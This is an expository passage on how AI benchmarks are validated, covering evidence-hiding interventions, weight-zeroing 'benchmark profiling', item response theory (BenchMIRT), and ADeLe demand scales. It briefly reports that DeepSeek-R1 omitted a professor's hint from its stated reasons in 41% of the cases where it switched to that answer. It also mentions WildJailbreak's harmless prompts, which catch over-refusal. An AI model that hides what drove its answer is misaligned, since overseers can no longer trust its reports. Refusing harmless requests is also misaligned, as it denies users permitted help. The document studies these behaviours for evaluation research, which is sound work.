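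HopToM shows that hiding evidence has less effect when the model has a second source of information about the answer. When You et al. added seven answer options, hiding the deciding paragraph lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 9.0 nats instead of 16.9 for Gemma, and by 4.0 instead of 12.5 for Qwen. On questions with five nested beliefs, the effect for Qwen fell to about 1 nat. The options probably let the models eliminate wrong answers without the paragraph. Options can also raise accuracy substantially. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4% when it could choose from a list, although GPT-6 Sol gained less than three percentage points.

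Edits can also produce inputs that models don't normally receive. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) compared plausible and implausible sentences with the same grammar. One plausible sentence is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", and its implausible counterpart is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". They argue that a model that relies on grammar should answer questions about both equally well.

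Accuracy was similar on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses, but with six it was more than 9 points higher on the plausible ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the median gap across question types and levels of nesting was 26.8 points. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models rely more on associations between words as sentences become more complex. This is reasonable, but the implausible sentences also contain odder verbs, such as "whistled at" for a train, which may themselves be harder to process. In a pilot with 24 people, plausibility helped at some levels of nesting and hurt at others. Each person read only one sentence, so the pilot can't show how large a gap is normal for people.

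Blocking attention is unusual in a different way, because the model never learned to work with part of its input hidden. The random paragraphs in You and colleagues' study are a good control for this. If the disruption itself had caused the drop, hiding a random paragraph would have caused one too.

Added difficulty is harder to rule out, because an edit that blocks a shortcut usually makes the task harder too. You et al. tested 20 people on three HopToM stories. On questions with four nested beliefs, they got 41.7% right when a simpler route was available and 6.7% right when each belief depended on a separate event. People may use the same shortcuts as models, or the second kind of question may require too much memory, since the participants couldn't reread the stories. Either way, a low score on shortcut-resistant questions doesn't show that a model lacks an ability that people have. MuSeToM's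 human reference is more useful here. Three graduate students scored 94% at judging whether a belief should change, so people can make this distinction.

### Where interventions could change the verdict

Interventions and component scores sometimes agree. In the economics exam, the reasoning score fell almost as much as accuracy when the red herring appeared. In HopToM, wrong answers that looked like answers to a shorter question did depend on that question's paragraph. In Lu and colleagues' CrossPanel experiment, the results with hints supported what the fact-by-fact audit had found about failures.

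The two can also differ in both directions. When Gema and colleagues asked 11 of their models to name the preference behind each piece of information, every model was right more than 80% of the time. The models thus scored high on evidence recovery, but their answers took the preferred side only about half the time. Chua and Evans found the reverse in DeepSeek-R1, which left out the professor's influence in 41% of the cases in which it switched to the professor's answer. An audit of its stated reasons would have missed that influence, although most of those answers probably depended on the hint.

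Editing MM-OCEAN's clips could replace some of the assumptions behind its cue questions with measurements. An evaluator could take the clip of the man whose raised eyebrows support a high rating for agreeableness and edit it so that his eyebrows stay still. New viewers would have to rate the edited clip, because the crowd's original rating would no longer apply. A second edit, to a detail that shouldn't matter, would show whether the editing itself affects the ratings.

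If the viewers' ratings and the model's rating both fall, the model uses the gesture, even if it failed every question about the gesture and the benchmark would therefore have counted its correct rating as prejudice. If only the viewers' ratings fall, the model's rating doesn't depend on the gesture the way theirs do, even if the model passed all three components. If the viewers' ratings don't fall, they didn't need the gesture to form their impression, and the rating of a model that missed it may still have been well founded.

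## Inferring sub-skills from patterns of success across tasks

To test whether answers depend on the evidence, an evaluator has to make new versions of each item. Other researchers use ordinary benchmark questions and infer the abilities behind the scores. They look at which models pass which questions, what each question seems to demand, or how scores change when part of a model is disabled. Unlike MM-OCEAN, which scores cue retrieval directly by asking about cues, these methods never ask a model about its evidence.

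### Disabling part of a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, measured how much ten benchmarks depend on each of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of stored facts. They followed four steps for each ability:

1. They had a language model, o4-mini, write 2,000 four-option questions that call for the ability. One question for inductive reasoning asks which letter follows A, C, E, G.
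2. They calculated how much each of the tested model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, matters for those questions. The importance of a weight is the absolute value of (gradient × weight), where the gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as the weight changes. This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero.
3. They set the most important 1.024% of weights to zero, but only in the model's MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately. Zeroing weights in the attention mechanism as well made the model's text incoherent.
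4. They ran the original and the damaged model on every benchmark and calculated an *ability impact score*:

impact = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

If the damage lowers accuracy from 75% to 70% on a four-option test, the score is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1, so the model has lost a tenth of its lead over guessing. A negative score means the damage raised accuracy.

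They profiled three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and published the full scores for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of five benchmarks, the table compares the ability with the highest impact to the ability that the benchmark's label suggests.

| Benchmark | Highest impact | Ability suggested by the label | Its rank out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.060 | Joint 6th |
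| LogiQA (logic) | Commonsense and temporal reasoning, 0.033 each | Deductive reasoning, 0.019 | 5th |
| CommonsenseQA | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 | Commonsense reasoning, 0.026 | Joint last |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 | Long-term knowledge, 0.086 | 4th |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 | Deductive reasoning, 0.068 | 2nd |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that labels such as "math" or "logic" don't fully describe what the benchmarks measure. But the same results would appear if the procedure failed to isolate the abilities. To rule that out, they would need to show that a model with the weights for one ability zeroed does worst on the questions for that ability, and that zeroing the same number of weights at random does less harm. They report neither test. Ten volunteers did pick the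 intended ability for 92.2% of sampled questions, which supports the choice of questions but not the choice of weights.

The ten impact scores for the code benchmark MBPP all lie between 0.092 and 0.132. Kim and colleagues take this narrow range as evidence that writing code needs a broad set of skills, but general damage to the model would also lower the MBPP score by a similar amount each time.

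Some of the published impact scores don't match the published accuracies either. On NQ-Open, zeroing the weights for contextual recall (remembering details from a passage) cut Llama's accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing scores zero on open-ended questions, so the impact should be 0.33, but the table gives 0.088. The corrected figure would be more than twice the 0.149 for contextual recall on HumanEval, another code benchmark, which weakens the claim that code benchmarks are the most sensitive. The paper also states that removing irrelevant abilities raised accuracy on LogiQA by 1–2 percentage points, but the most negative score there is −0.0098, a gain of at most 0.7 points on a four-option test.

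The evidence that the three models have similar profiles is also weak. On the similarity measure Kim and colleagues use, which runs from 0 to 1, the models average 0.64 and always exceed 0.5, which they treat as the reference line. But unrelated profiles can easily score above 0.5. By the published formula, with logarithms to base 2, Llama's GSM8K profile and a randomly shuffled copy of it score about 0.80 on average, so the models would agree less than shuffled profiles do. Some software takes a square root before subtracting from 1, which would lower the shuffled score to about 0.56. If Kim and colleagues calculated similarity that way, the models agree only slightly more than shuffled profiles would.

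### Abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, needs no access to a model's weights. In its simplest form, it gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The evaluator has only a table of which models passed which questions, and a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. A common extension multiplies ability minus difficulty (θ − b) by a *discrimination* value, which is high when a question sharply separates strong models from weak ones.

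With two abilities, each question has a weight for each of them:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the question's weights for the two abilities, and *d* sets its overall difficulty. Suppose Model F has a safety ability of 2 and a reasoning ability of 0, Model G has the reverse, and *d* is 1 for every question.

| Question | Safety weight | Reasoning weight | Model F passes | Model G passes |
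|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Solve a logic puzzle | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Answer without relying on a stereotype | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

F and G do equally well on the stereotype question for different reasons, and only their results on the other questions reveal the difference.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies this kind of model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 used six general-reasoning benchmarks and ten benchmarks from its own safety suite, but did not include these categories in the program's input. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The table shows how strongly the models' scores on selected benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

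| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of an inferred dimension is arbitrary. Ai2 counts HarmBench and WildJailbreak as aligned with their goal, so the minus signs for both benchmarks probably mean that high values on the "safety" dimension stand for unsafe behaviour.

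BBQ tests for social stereotypes, but its scores follow reasoning ability much more closely than safety. One of its questions describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who did what. WMDP asks about dangerous knowledge and gives credit for refusing or not knowing, so models that reason worse tend to look safer on it.

Other benchmarks mix different kinds of question. Scores on HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests correlate with the safety dimension, but scores on its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, do so much less. WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts include 250 harmless ones, to catch models that refuse too readily. Scores on those correlate more with the reasoning dimension. A single average hides these differences. The correlations are somewhat circular, however, because Ai2 used each benchmark's questions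 to help define the dimensions it then compares the benchmark with.

BenchMIRT also predicts answers that were not in its training data. It correctly predicted whether a model would pass a question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model does about as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. That baseline ignores differences in difficulty between questions, so part of the gain may come simply from accounting for them. A comparison with a single-ability model would show how much the second dimension adds, but Ai2 doesn't report one. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their predicted performance on randomly held-out questions.

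### Rating what each question demands

An alternative is to define the abilities before looking at any results. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate what each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other minds. For quantitative reasoning, basic arithmetic gets a low rating and an Olympiad-level proof gets a high one. The resulting collection, described in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, has 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5, using written rubrics, according to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method.

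A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. If it passes 70% of questions at level 3 of logical reasoning and 30% at level 4, its ability is about 3.5. This figure depends only on the model's own results, whereas BenchMIRT's ability estimates also depend on the other models in the table.

Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the study, reports profiles for 15 models in *ADeLe*. Tests described as measuring "reasoning" vary so much in what they demand that the same model can score above 90% on one and below 15% on another. Some tests of logical reasoning also depend heavily on specialised knowledge.

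The method predicted success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. According to the study's supplement, the predictions came from separate programs, called assessors, which Zhou and colleagues trained to predict a model's success from a task's demands. Microsoft instead describes the predictions as a comparison of a model's ability profile with those demands. Since the assessors made the predictions, the 88% shows that the demand ratings help predict success but doesn't directly confirm the 18 ability scores. It also can't be compared with BenchMIRT's 79%, because the models and questions differ.

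The scales also have an upper limit. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that no question is rated above 5, which makes the estimates for the strongest models less reliable. If a model passes most level-5 questions, the data include no level at which it succeeds only half the time.

### Real abilities or products of the analysis

Even perfect data on which models pass which questions isn't enough to determine what abilities exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes two theories that can fit the same scores. In one, two separate abilities are related. In the other, a general ability affects every test, and each pair of tests also shares a narrower ability.

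Suppose that tests 1 and 2 measure one ability and tests 3 and 4 another. Scores correlate at 0.64 within each pair and at 0.32 between pairs. Under the first theory, each test correlates at 0.8 with its ability, and the abilities correlate at 0.5:

within a pair: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64; between pairs: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32

Under the second theory, each test correlates at √0.32, or about 0.57, with the general ability and equally with an unrelated narrower one:

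within a pair: 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64; between pairs: 0.32

Collecting more scores of the same kind would not help, because both theories predict the same correlations. Earlier analyses of language models also found different numbers of abilities. According to Zhou and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilic and colleagues found one general factor.

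People name inferred abilities after looking at the results. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that a single dimension was too weak to explain models' results, but the analysis could not identify what the additional dimensions represent. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) instead fixes in advance which questions belong to which ability, following the categories set by the designers of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The data can then count against that structure. Zhou and colleagues also fix their abilities in advance, but acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture and that they chose theirs partly so that people could understand it.

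Inferred dimensions also depend on the set of models. If every developer that trained a model to reason well also trained it carefully to be safe, the two abilities would rise together, and BenchMIRT might find only one dimension. Ai2 got the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis from scratch, but this doesn't show that they would appear with models other than the 100 it analyzed, all released by March 2025. Ai2 also cautions that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

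A hundred models is also a small sample for this kind of analysis. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated results under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. It found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and question-level results when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Closely related models make the effective sample even smaller, because they tend to pass and fail the same questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore selected its 114 models so that no two models' right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

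Changing an ability and measuring the effect on results would give better evidence, as Stanford AIMS Lab suggests. For example, researchers could give a model additional safety training and check that its results change on the questions BenchMIRT links to safety but not on the reasoning questions. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by removing weights, but it would be much more convincing with the missing controls.

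### From an ability to a particular answer

A shortcut that works across a whole benchmark can look like an ability. For example, models with more stored knowledge about famous genes would probably pass more of Zhang and Li's single-cell questions, even without the data. An item-response model would then produce a consistent dimension that predicts success well. An evaluator might reasonably name it "data analysis", although it would mostly reflect that knowledge. Demand ratings have a similar weakness. If GPT-4o rated the questions as demanding data analysis, each correct answer from memory would raise a model's apparent ability to analyse data.

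Both methods can allow for guessing on average. Zhou and colleagues also consider how hard a question is to guess and how atypical it is, which matters when a system may have been trained on similar questions. Item-response models can include a minimum chance of success. Suppose such a model estimates that a system has a 10% chance of knowing the answer to a four-option question and otherwise guesses at random. The system will be right 32.5% of the time (10% + 90% × 0.25), and 69% of those right answers will be guesses (22.5 ÷ 32.5). But the model assigns every right answer to such a question the same 69% chance of being a guess, whether the system guessed or used the evidence.

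Item-response analysis may be more useful for finding questions that need a closer look. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* develops a version of it for benchmarks with many questions that a model can solve from the image alone or the text alone. But finding such a question doesn't show whether a particular model solved it that way.
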